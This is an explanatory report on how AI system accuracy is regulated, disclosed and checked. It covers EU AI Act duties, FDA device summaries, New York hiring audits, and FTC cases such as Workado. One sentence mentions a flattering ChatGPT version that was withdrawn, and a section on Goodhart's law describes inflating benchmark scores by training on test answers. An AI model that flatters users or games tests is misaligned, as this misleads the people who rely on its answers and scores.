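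Serious incidents must be reported without a request. Osborne Clarke's text defines them as incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only the last of these, because device law has its own system for reporting injuries and deaths.

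These reports will have the same weaknesses as NHTSA's crash reports. They don't show how much the system was used, and providers can report only the incidents they find out about. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software was involved.

### Later dates and a long exemption

Most of these duties have not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, moved the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. It attributes the change to delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities.

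The postponement covers the sections of the Act containing Articles 11, 13, 15 and 26. Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter, but they apply only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define a high-risk system are among those postponed. Companies are therefore unlikely to have to report anything under either article before December 2027. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. It can no longer make the template compulsory, and a compulsory template would have made companies' plans easier to compare.

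A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before its new deadline may go on selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate final deadline in 2030. A company could launch a skin cancer program in July 2028 and sell it to private clinics for years without having to declare its accuracy under the AI Act.

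This exemption rewards companies for leaving software alone, though the usual argument for such exemptions is that a company shouldn't have to redo work it completed under the old rules. A provider has to meet every requirement of the Act if it makes a significant change to an ageing model, but not if it lets the model become less accurate. In the Perth study of hospital admissions, regular retraining kept the forecasts more accurate as conditions changed. The regulation doesn't settle whether retraining on newer data counts as a change of design.

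Makers of some medical devices may also have fewer duties than the Act now lists. By August 2027 the Commission has to specify where existing product law already gives equal or better protection, and it may limit the Act's requirements for those products, including the requirements on accuracy and instructions. If it limited the accuracy requirements for medical devices, what makers declare about accuracy would depend on device law.

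### The missing accuracy standard

A provider needs some way to show that its system's level of accuracy is "appropriate". European product laws usually leave such details to harmonised standards, which industry, public bodies and other interested groups draft together. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a company that follows the standard is presumed to have met the corresponding part of the law. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't follow them has to prove its compliance in another way.

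The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards covering ten areas, including accuracy. Its 2025 request set a deadline of 31 August that year. The two bodies missed it, and CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

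EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presented it in July. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider in any sector organises its work, and a company can have excellent procedures for testing, documenting and correcting its software but still sell a program that misses too many cancers.

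The accuracy standard is further behind, and its number has changed. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected the draft prEN 18229-2 to cover accuracy and robustness together. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, listed that draft under the title "Transparency". Accuracy now has its own draft, prEN 18229-4, which StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes. DIN, the German standards institute, opened its project for the new draft on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN's page for the older draft still has "Accuracy and robustness" in the title, but its summary is about transparency.

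EN 18286 took about a year to go from the start of public consultation to legal effect. At that pace, consultation on the accuracy standard would have to begin around the end of 2026 for the standard to be ready when the first duties start in December 2027. Companies also need time to apply the standard, so it will help them less if it is ready only just before the deadline.

The finished standard may contain few numbers. The Commission wants it to require providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics, taking account of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It also wants the standard to include metrics and "suitably defined levels" for particular kinds of system, but only "where justified". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect a standard mostly about procedure, because uses vary so much and experts often disagree on an acceptable error rate even within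 one field. They also point out that European standards bodies tend to avoid hard moral questions.

A single minimum performance level for all high-risk systems would make little sense. A sensitivity of 90% might be excellent for one disease and unacceptable for another, and sensitivity doesn't apply to many systems because they don't detect anything. But if the standard leaves the level entirely to providers, an authority will have to argue about it case by case, after the product is on sale. A provider could follow every step, declare a sensitivity of 70% and maintain that this was appropriate. The authority would need evidence about alternatives and the harm from errors to show otherwise.

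### What American device summaries disclose

In the United States, a company usually has to send its evidence to the FDA before selling a medical device, and the FDA publishes a summary. Most AI devices use a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Substantial equivalence doesn't necessarily establish how the device would perform at a particular hospital.

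*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the public summaries of all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024.

| Information in the summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 54 | 32.1% |
| Both sensitivity and specificity | 49 | 29.2% |
| Sex of the people tested | 73 | 43.5% |
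| Race or ethnicity of the people tested | 26 | 15.5% |
| Plan for later changes to the software | 28 | 16.7% |

The study's discussion section gives the share with complete sensitivity and specificity as "less than one-fifth", but the study's own counts work out to 29.2%.

The other 119 manufacturers may not have hidden anything. About three-quarters of the devices were for radiology, where many programs outline organs or improve image quality. Sensitivity and specificity are the wrong metrics for these programs because they don't answer a yes-or-no question. The share of summaries that omit a performance figure they should have included is therefore probably well below 70%, though the study doesn't allow a precise estimate.

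The figures on race and ethnicity are harder to excuse, because a manufacturer can describe the people in its test data whatever the program does. An earlier review that Almarie and colleagues cite found such information for only 3.6% of the 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Disclosure has since improved, but about five in six of the 2024 summaries still didn't include it. The NICE committee could see that studies of DERM had included almost nobody with black skin and could restrict DERM's use accordingly. A hospital that had only a typical American summary couldn't make the same check. Listing the patients' ethnicity doesn't by itself show whether the device performed equally well for each group.

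Comparing a new program with an older product doesn't fill these gaps. Almarie and colleagues found that manufacturers had used 141 different older devices as their main comparison, and 50 of them did not use machine learning. A new program may be equivalent to such a device in purpose and safety, but the older device's record can't show how often the new program's model makes mistakes.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a reissue of guidance first finalised in December 2024, explains how manufacturers can get approval for specified software changes in advance. This lets them correct drift without a new application for every update. But after an update, the figures in the original summary may describe software that hospitals no longer use, so buyers need to ask which version produced them.

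### From draft guidance to duties after sale

The FDA has proposed asking manufacturers for more. Its January 2025 draft guidance covers AI devices from design to maintenance (Morrison Foerster, 2025). According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA increasingly expects developers to test devices on representative populations and monitor them for drift after sale. If manufacturers followed this advice, many of the gaps in the 2024 summaries would probably shrink.

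Guidance does not bind manufacturers, though, and a draft carries even less weight. The document was still a draft on 2 May 2026, according to *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026). The final version is on the "B-list" of the FDA's guidance agenda, which is for documents the agency intends to publish if resources permit.

In September 2025 the FDA also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, but the request didn't require anyone to report anything. It asked which metrics hospitals and manufacturers use, where their data come from and what prompts them to investigate a decline in performance.

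Manufacturers are legally required to tell the FDA, generally within 30 days, that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, or that it malfunctioned in a way that could do so. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death. The FDA makes many of these reports public, but like the European ones, they don't include how much the device was used. It may also be unclear whether a program "malfunctioned" when it missed a cancer, because a program with a sensitivity of 96% is expected to miss 4 in 100 cancers.

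### Whether missing studies predict recalls

If devices with poor public evidence failed more often, that would be one reason to demand better disclosure. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker and colleagues, 2025) examined this for 903 devices. The FDA's summaries reported a clinical study for 505 of them, stated that there had been none for 218, and were unclear for the remaining 180.

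Manufacturers recalled 43 of the devices. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for those with one. The difference is hard to attribute to chance, but it could have causes other than the lack of a study. For example, devices on sale for longer have had more time to be recalled, and some kinds of device may be less likely to need a clinical study and more prone to faults.

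After the researchers adjusted for other differences, the estimate for missing study information was 1.39, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.52. A value of 1 would mean no association with recalls, so the data are compatible with a slightly lower risk, no difference or a risk more than three times as high. An estimated ratio is normally close to the square root of its interval's two ends multiplied together, which here would be about 1.7. The discrepancy may reflect an unusual method or a misprint.

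With only 43 recalls, no adjustment could have separated the possible causes very well. Recalls are also a poor measure of how accurately a program reads scans, because a manufacturer may recall a device over a display fault or a labelling error, and a program that misses more cancers than promised may never be recalled. The study gives regulators a reason to look more closely at devices without clinical studies, but the main argument for disclosure is that buyers can't judge a device without evidence.

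### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models mostly concern catastrophes. In Europe, providers of new models have had transparency and copyright duties since 2 August 2025, while those with older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Every provider must prepare information for companies that build products on its model, and technical documentation for the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

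The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. It presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also evaluate them, include the results in their documentation and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, including how they tested it and why they consider the remaining risk acceptable. They must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. According to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, following such a code doesn't create a presumption of conformity, unlike following a harmonised standard. Providers may still show that they comply by relying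 on a code that the Commission has judged adequate.

California and New York have passed laws with similar aims. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect in January 2027.

| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training threshold for the strictest duties | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
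| Revenue threshold | None | $500 million a year for the fullest duties | $500 million a year |
| Who receives incident reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | State government |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

SB 53 requires a company that releases a new model above the threshold to publish a report giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Companies above the revenue threshold must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. They must also publish their general approach to managing such risks and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

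A company can do all this without publishing any figures on ordinary performance. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The flattering version of ChatGPT would probably not have counted as a reportable incident, although OpenAI withdrew it within about a week. SB 53 also does not regulate how a company produces the benchmark scores in its announcements. Companies can choose the effort setting, the scaffold and the number of attempts, and can leave out a benchmark on which their model did badly.

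One justification for the narrow focus is that state officials could hardly check the accuracy of a chatbot's answers on every subject, but they might give proper attention to a small number of reports about the most serious dangers. However, these laws don't help a school or law firm that wants to know how often a model's answers contain made-up facts.

### Whether computing power is the right threshold

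Legislators based the threshold on computing power because developers can estimate it before training begins, when a model's exact capabilities are still unknown. The amount of computing is also harder to dispute than a benchmark score. However, the threshold identifies the most capable models only if they need the most computing.

SB 53 requires release reports only for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that trained a leading model with less computing would not have to publish one.

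SB 53 reduces this risk somewhat by counting the computing used to fine-tune and modify a model as well as the original training. If a company develops several models from one base model that took a lot of computing to train, each of them could cross the threshold.

Europe's threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover every model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computing if its capabilities justify it. This makes the European rules less likely to become outdated, though a fixed threshold will probably cover fewer of the most capable models as training methods improve. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computing as they did the year before to reach the same capability. A model that took 10^26 operations in one year would take about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and would fall below the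 European threshold within another year.

An outsider who overestimated the computing power used to train a model might wrongly conclude that the law covered it and that the company had broken the law by not publishing a report. A regulator therefore needs the developer's own records to decide which models the law covers. California has some protection against an outdated threshold because SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

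### Selection rates in hiring

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, allows employers to screen applicants with certain automated tools only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Employers must post a summary of the audit, including figures about the tools, on their websites and tell applicants about the tools at least ten working days before using them.

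The figure that the auditor has to calculate is an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 20% of the men who apply and 15% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The law requires ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. It doesn't prohibit any particular ratio, although a low one may be evidence of discrimination under other laws.

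The ratio doesn't measure whether the tool chooses suitable people. A program that picked applicants at random, ignoring their qualifications, would have ratios close to 1 in a large enough sample. Equal selection rates can also hide unequal accuracy. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, 300 of each are well qualified, and the tool selects 200 of each. If 180 of the selected men but only 90 of the selected women are well qualified, the impact ratio is 1.0, even though the tool selected 60% of the well-qualified men and 30% of the well-qualified women.

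The published ratio may also describe other employers' applicants. An auditor can pool data from several employers that use the same tool, and an employer may rely on the result if it contributed data or has never used the tool before. This helps small employers, which have too few applicants to calculate a meaningful ratio. But the pooled ratio can differ from the ratio at any one employer, just as the average AUROC of Epic's sepsis model does not predict its performance at a given hospital.

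Employers have published few of these audits. Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or substantially assist it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no audit on its website has no such tool, believes that the law doesn't cover its tool or is ignoring the law. An employer whose ratios look bad also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply, so the published audits may give too favourable a picture.

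The city has done little to check whether companies comply. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city department responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied largely on complaints and had received only two in two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because applicants rarely know why they were rejected.

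Hiring software is also an Annex III system under the AI Act. From December 2027, a provider that brings a new hiring program to the European market will have to declare the program's accuracy, which New York doesn't require. But most providers of Annex III systems may assess their own compliance, while New York requires an independent auditor.

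## How reported figures are checked and false claims punished

In the United States, a company that advertises a performance figure must have a "reasonable basis" for it, even if no law required the company to publish the figure. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, holds that any objective claim about a product implies that the advertiser has such a basis. Under the FTC's 1984 policy statement on advertising evidence, a company that lacks one when the advertisement appears has broken the law, even if the figure later turns out to be right.

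How much evidence the company needs depends on the type of claim, the product, the harm if the claim is false, the benefit if it is true, the cost of gathering evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable. A claim about a cancer detector's error rate therefore needs more evidence than one about a spelling checker's. If the company advertises a certain level of proof, as in "tests prove", it must have at least that level. It also needs evidence for anything a reasonable reader would take the advertisement to imply.

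The FTC can charge that a claim was false, or that the company lacked adequate evidence for it. For the second charge, the FTC can ask what evidence the company had and judge whether it was enough, without measuring the product's performance itself. This is a big advantage because the agency rarely has its own test data.

### Workado's 98.3%

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a program that marks sentences a language model probably wrote. Unlimited use cost $49 a month. The company's website claimed the program was 98.3% accurate on text from ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Bard.

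According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), Workado had neither built the model nor tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted, which was mostly marketing copy and other plain prose. Students in Norway had developed the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it on a public website. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and Workado took the 98.3% figure from their tests on academic text. The students had also published their results on non-academic text, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model recognised only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

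The FTC also mislabelled a figure. Its April 2025 announcement gave the detector's "accuracy rate" on general text as 53% and compared it to a coin toss, but 53.2% is the detector's sensitivity, the share of AI-written texts it correctly flags. If that figure and the 74.5% accuracy both come from the students' test, and half of the texts in that test were AI-written, the specificity is 2 × 74.5 − 53.2 = 95.8%. The detector would then wrongly flag about 4% of human-written texts, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The case against Workado still holds, since 74.5% is also far below 98.3%.

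Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's final order, issued in August 2025 and normally in force for 20 years, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has "competent and reliable evidence". It needs this evidence every time it makes a claim, so a test that was good enough at launch may not support the same advertisement years later. Workado must also keep its test data and records of why it chose its metrics, how it kept training and test data apart, and why the test data suited the expected use.

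The order required Workado to email its subscribers about the settlement, but not to refund them or pay anything else. If it had 1,000 subscribers, for example, it would have kept all of the $49,000 a month they paid. Fines of up to $53,088 per violation apply only if Workado breaks the order, so a company's first false claim leads to little more than legal fees and embarrassment.

Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector to independent testing. The FTC declined, saying that the duty to have evidence was enough. The second group also wanted Workado to publish the detector's performance on its website. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) had described a similar duty to post a statement of the evidence within a day of making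 a claim. The final order doesn't contain that duty, although it still refers to a provision called "Public Statement Regarding Competent and Reliable Evidence". Customers can't demand Workado's test records as the FTC can.

### Pieces and its severe hallucinations

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a generative AI product that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, where a hallucination is something the model has made up. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces and said an investigation had found the company's metrics "likely inaccurate". The announcement gave no other rate and did not explain how the office reached its conclusion.

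Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its rate was accurate, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024). The company said the press release misrepresented the agreement, which by its account doesn't mention safety and deals only with how Pieces reports hallucinations. It also said it had built its own system for classifying the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries because no industry-wide system exists.

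Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff know how far to rely on them. The agreement lasts five years, but the attorney general can end it after one if Pieces asks. Pieces paid no penalty, though Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (2024).

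Neither side published the data that would settle the dispute, and the advertised figure is very hard to prove. By the rule of three, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 summary in 100,000 contains one. If a doctor needed five minutes to compare each summary with the patient's record, the check would take 25,000 hours. The company could instead check a sample with other software, but then it would also have to show how many errors that software misses.

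The definition of "severe" matters even more than the sample size. Suppose 100,000 summaries contain 3,000 made-up statements. The company's severe hallucination rate would be 1 per 100,000 if it classified one of them as severe, and 60 per 100,000 if it classified 60 that way. Pieces fairly pointed out that nobody else had defined the categories, but that is a reason to publish the definition and the total number of hallucinations alongside the rate.

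### Unrepresentative figures and missing ones

The evidence rule works best against a company like Workado, whose figure was wrong for the advertised use, and less well when a figure is true but unrepresentative. For example, the first version of Epic's sepsis model had AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 at nine hospitals in one network. An advertisement could name the hospital where the model scored 0.72, give only that figure, and contain no false statement.

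The FTC could still object, because its policy on deception also covers omissions that are likely to mislead. It would have to argue that a reasonable buyer would take 0.72 as typical. That argument is weaker if a footnote explains where the figure comes from, even if it leaves out the other eight hospitals. The same difficulty arises when a developer publishes only the best of several benchmark runs and describes that run truthfully.

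IntelliVision, a Californian maker of face recognition software, advertised "zero gender or racial bias" without defining bias. The FTC charged it with making false or unsupported claims. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and later the FTC's chairman, agreed with the charge but didn't want the agency to decide what bias means. In his *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), he argued that a company that leaves the meaning to its customers must have evidence for every reasonable interpretation. One such interpretation is that the false positive rate and the false negative rate are each the same across groups, which was not true of IntelliVision's software. By the same reasoning, a company that advertises "99.8% accuracy" for a skin cancer program should be able to show that 99.8% of its answers are right, because most people understand accuracy that way.

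A company that publishes no figure has much less to prove. Workado's advertisements also called its detector "one of the most trusted in the industry", but the FTC challenged only the 98% figure. If regulators punish unsupported numbers but tolerate vague praise, a cautious company has a reason to stop publishing numbers. Withholding information can also be unlawful. The FTC once charged the tractor maker International Harvester with causing substantial harm to many people by failing to disclose material facts. A case over a missing error rate would be harder unless the FTC could show that the omission misled or seriously harmed customers.

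In July 2026 the FTC proposed treating AI companies' general marketing as a kind of accuracy claim. The FTC says the companies have presented their products as giving the best answer possible within technical and resource limits (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement*, 2026). A company that secretly steers its model away from the correct answer could therefore be deceiving customers, even if it has never published a figure. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) applies this even to steering meant to comply with a state law, and names Colorado's AI Act as an example. A company could avoid the problem by disclosing that its model has other aims.

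In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, object that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Their objection is strongest for political and historical questions, where the FTC would have to decide which answer a model should have given. It is weaker for a claim like Workado's, which anyone can test on texts of known origin. The proposal targets deliberate steering and would not require companies to measure or publish ordinary errors.

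The FTC still brings cases over specific products. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total to settle charges that they deceived customers about "Active Listening", an AI-powered marketing service. Unlike the Workado order, these orders required payment, but the charges concerned what the service was rather than a disputed error rate.

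### Who checks, and what they can see

Authorities usually open such cases after a claim has been public for some time. Others can check a figure earlier or more directly, but they differ in their access to the system, their funding and their typical failures.

| Who checks | What they can see | Who pays | How the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The provider | The model, its training data and all test results | The provider | It chooses a favourable test or relies on someone else's |
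| A hired auditor | What the client supplies | The client | A strict auditor may lose the client |
| A body that assesses products before sale | Technical documents and the manufacturer's test reports | Usually the manufacturer | It may miss later changes and problems in real use |
| A government laboratory with hidden test data | The system's answers to the laboratory's cases | Taxpayers | The test may not resemble real use |
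| Researchers with access to data from use | Real cases and their outcomes | Universities, hospitals or grants | Access can end, and results often come late |

Self-declaration is inexpensive and draws on the person who knows the system best. It can work if the provider has to keep its records and expects somebody to ask for them, which is the idea behind the Workado order. Otherwise, an outsider can't tell whether the provider tested the system carefully or chose a test that would make it look good.

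A hired auditor provides a second check on a company's figures but has a conflict of interest, because the company chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors of hiring software in New York also rely on employers or vendors for the data they use to calculate selection rates, so they may not notice if some applicants are missing. A public body could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors to companies and collecting the fees itself, but the auditors would still depend on the companies for data.

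Bodies that assess products before sale can demand documents that customers never see, and can keep a product off the market. But approval doesn't guarantee that a product's advertising is correct. Skin Analytics called DERM's negative predictive value an "accuracy" in its announcement of the product's European approval.

NIST's face recognition tests avoid the problem of developers choosing their own tests. Developers send NIST their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers can't see. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of two pictures of the same person in which the software fails to match them. The false match rate is the share of comparisons of two different people in which the software mistakes them for the same person. A developer can lower either rate by moving the decision threshold, but this raises the other, so NIST compares programs' false non-match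 rates at the same false match rate. It also publishes results by sex and region of birth.

IntelliVision told business customers that its software had one of the highest accuracy rates on the market. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of IntelliVision Technologies Corp* (2024), the company submitted its software to NIST for testing in 2019, 2022 and 2023, and in December 2023 the software was not among the 100 best programs by false non-match rate. NIST's results also showed that the software's error rates differed by sex and region of birth. The FTC could therefore compare the advertising with public results instead of designing its own test or arguing about the company's.

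The FTC settled the case with a final order, which it had announced would bar IntelliVision from misrepresenting its software's accuracy or its performance across groups. But the company had advertised its software as free of bias until early 2024, about five years after it first sent software to NIST. NIST measures performance but doesn't police advertising, so a published result has little effect on a false claim until somebody compares the two.

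NIST's test also leaves out much of the product. IntelliVision's parent company sold a home security system that used the software to check people's faces before giving them access to the system. A false match could give a stranger access, and a false non-match would deny it to the owner. How often these errors happen depends on the system's camera, the lighting and the threshold the manufacturer chose, and NIST's test doesn't reproduce these conditions. Investigators also need a company's records, because the test could not have revealed that IntelliVision had trained its software on about 100,000 people instead of the "millions of faces" it advertised.

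Researchers with data from real use can check outcomes that laboratory tests don't measure, such as whether a patient developed sepsis. Hospital researchers used their own patients' records to show that the first version of Epic's sepsis model performed worse than Epic had reported. But hospitals were already using the model by then, and researchers without a hospital's cooperation couldn't have done the study. A company that controls the data can refuse access to critics, or grant it only for questions it expects to do well on. A legal right of access would prevent this, though patients' privacy would still require limits on who sees the records.

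### Goodhart's law

Even an independent check can lose its value once companies know how it works. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down when a central bank relies on it to control the economy. The general version, known as Goodhart's law, is that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. The law covers several kinds of behaviour, some of them harmless.

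Sometimes a company raises its score by improving its product, which is the reason for publishing scores. For example, if NIST's results show that a program makes more false matches for women, the developer may train it on more photographs of women.

Training a model for a particular test raises its score more than its ability. Suppose a model can answer 70% of the questions in some field, and a regulator judges it by a public test. If the developer trains it on the answers to 60% of the test questions, its score will be 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 70% = 88%, but it will still get only 70% on new questions. Scores can become inflated without any intent to cheat, since developers who look at the same benchmark every day will tend to work on whatever raises their score.

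Selective recording changes the reported figure without changing the system. It is the worst kind of distortion for accountability because it can also destroy the evidence that would expose it. A company can classify a severe error as moderate, or leave out patients for whom the software performed poorly. Under California's old disengagement rules, a company could lower its count by telling drivers to take over later. A driver who waits too long may cause a crash, so trying to lower the count can also increase the danger.

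### Hidden tests and random inspection

People who favour performance rules can reply that Goodhart's law is a reason to improve checks, not to give up on measurement. Schools change their exam questions every year, and tax authorities audit some returns at random. Regulators could likewise change the tests they use for AI and audit some reported results at random.

Hidden tests largely prevent developers from training on the answers. The protection weakens if a developer can submit many versions and keep the one that scores best. A laboratory can limit the number of submissions or base the final result on fresh questions.

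Rotating a test's questions can make the test harder. When Cognition replaced version 1.1 of its coding benchmark with version 2.0, the score of the model SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. With a fixed pass mark of 40%, the model would have passed version 1.1 and failed version 2.0. A regulator can avoid this by running both versions on the same models and adjusting the pass mark before the new one takes effect.

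Neither method helps against selective recording, because catching it requires someone to inspect the records. Suppose a company has wrongly classified 20 of 1,000 incidents as harmless. An inspector who examines 100 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20, assuming she recognises any error she sees. The company can't know which files she will pick, so hiding a few incidents becomes risky. Whether that risk deters the company depends on the penalty, and an order like the one against Workado would not deter many companies.

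Random inspection also takes much less work than measuring a very low error rate again. The invented company had 3,000 made-up statements in its 100,000 summaries and called only one of those statements severe. Independent doctors could review 200 of the 3,000, chosen at random. If they judged four of them severe, the best estimate would be 60 severe errors among the 3,000, with a 95% interval from about 23 to 150. The inspector would need only 200 reviews, instead of 300,000, to show that the advertised rate was far too low.

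This works only for incidents the company has recorded. To find the others, the inspector needs records the company doesn't control, such as police reports for car crashes or a cancer registry for missed melanomas. For a made-up sentence in a hospital summary, the only such record may be the patient's chart, which someone has to read.

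## What a reporting duty would need to contain

Outsiders can check a performance figure only if someone has made a definite claim and kept the records behind it. One figure from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) lacks most of what they would need. The DWP uses a machine learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advances of Universal Credit, a benefit for people who are out of work or on low incomes. An employee reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay. The DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public register of algorithms, describes the model as "around 3 times more effective" at identifying fraud risk than a random control group.

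This ratio doesn't show how many flagged people were honest. The DWP estimates that fraud and error account for between almost nothing and £60 million (7.5%) of the £0.8 billion it pays in advances each year. If 1% of requests are fraudulent, a model three times as good as random selection is correct for 3% of the people it flags, compared with 21% if 7% of requests are fraudulent. The DWP doesn't publish the percentage of requests that are fraudulent or the percentage of flagged people the model is correct about.

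The control group is unclear too. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), an earlier fairness assessment, gives the ratio as 2.9 and says the control sample combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample came from each group, the ratio could hardly exceed 2, because the sample's fraud rate would be at least half the rate among high-risk requests. More likely, the DWP drew the same percentage of each group, which would make the sample representative of all requests, but the assessment should state clearly how the sample was drawn.

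### Twelve items

A duty that prevented such gaps would have to cover at least the following.

| Item | What the report has to contain | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and intended purpose | The ability claimed, and for which cases and users | A company presents a result for melanoma as one for all cancers |
| Version and settings | The exact software, tools and options tested | Customers get a different system from the one tested |
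| Metric, unit of analysis and threshold | The formula, what counts as one trial, and the score that leads to action | A company reports results per patient when staff face many alerts per patient |
| Test data and exclusions | Source, dates, how testers established the truth, and which cases they left out | Leakage or the removal of hard cases raises the score |
| Uncertainty | Counts and a 95% interval | Readers mistake luck in a small test for good performance |
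| Subgroups | The same figures, with counts, for relevant groups | A good average masks failures in a small group |
| Comparator and target | Results of the alternative under the same conditions, and a minimum level fixed in advance | A company picks a weak rival, or decides afterwards what is good enough |
| Rates in use | Errors found, the amount of use, and how anyone looked for errors | Buyers rely on a laboratory result |
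| Changes | New versions, thresholds and definitions since the last report | A new definition looks like an improvement |
| Signatory | A named person with authority over the system | Provider and deployer blame each other |
| Access | Who may inspect which records, and for how long | Nobody can test the claim |
| Triggers | A regular deadline, and events that require a new report | A company advertises an old figure for a changed system |

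Several of these items extend the evaluation contract that Lin and colleagues propose for deployed systems. Some also match known faults in companies' paperwork. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a scheme for finding gaps in documentation under the AI Act, lists among these gaps unsuitable metrics, missing acceptance thresholds, testing only under laboratory conditions and a lack of monitoring in use. It doesn't count a description such as "better than baseline" as a threshold, so "3 times more effective" wouldn't count either.

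A reporting duty would need to include a target, which existing rules tend to leave out. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to publish the accuracy of software that removes posts. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the law doesn't define accuracy or require a target. A platform could define accuracy as the share of removals that users have not successfully appealed, and improve its figure by granting fewer appeals.

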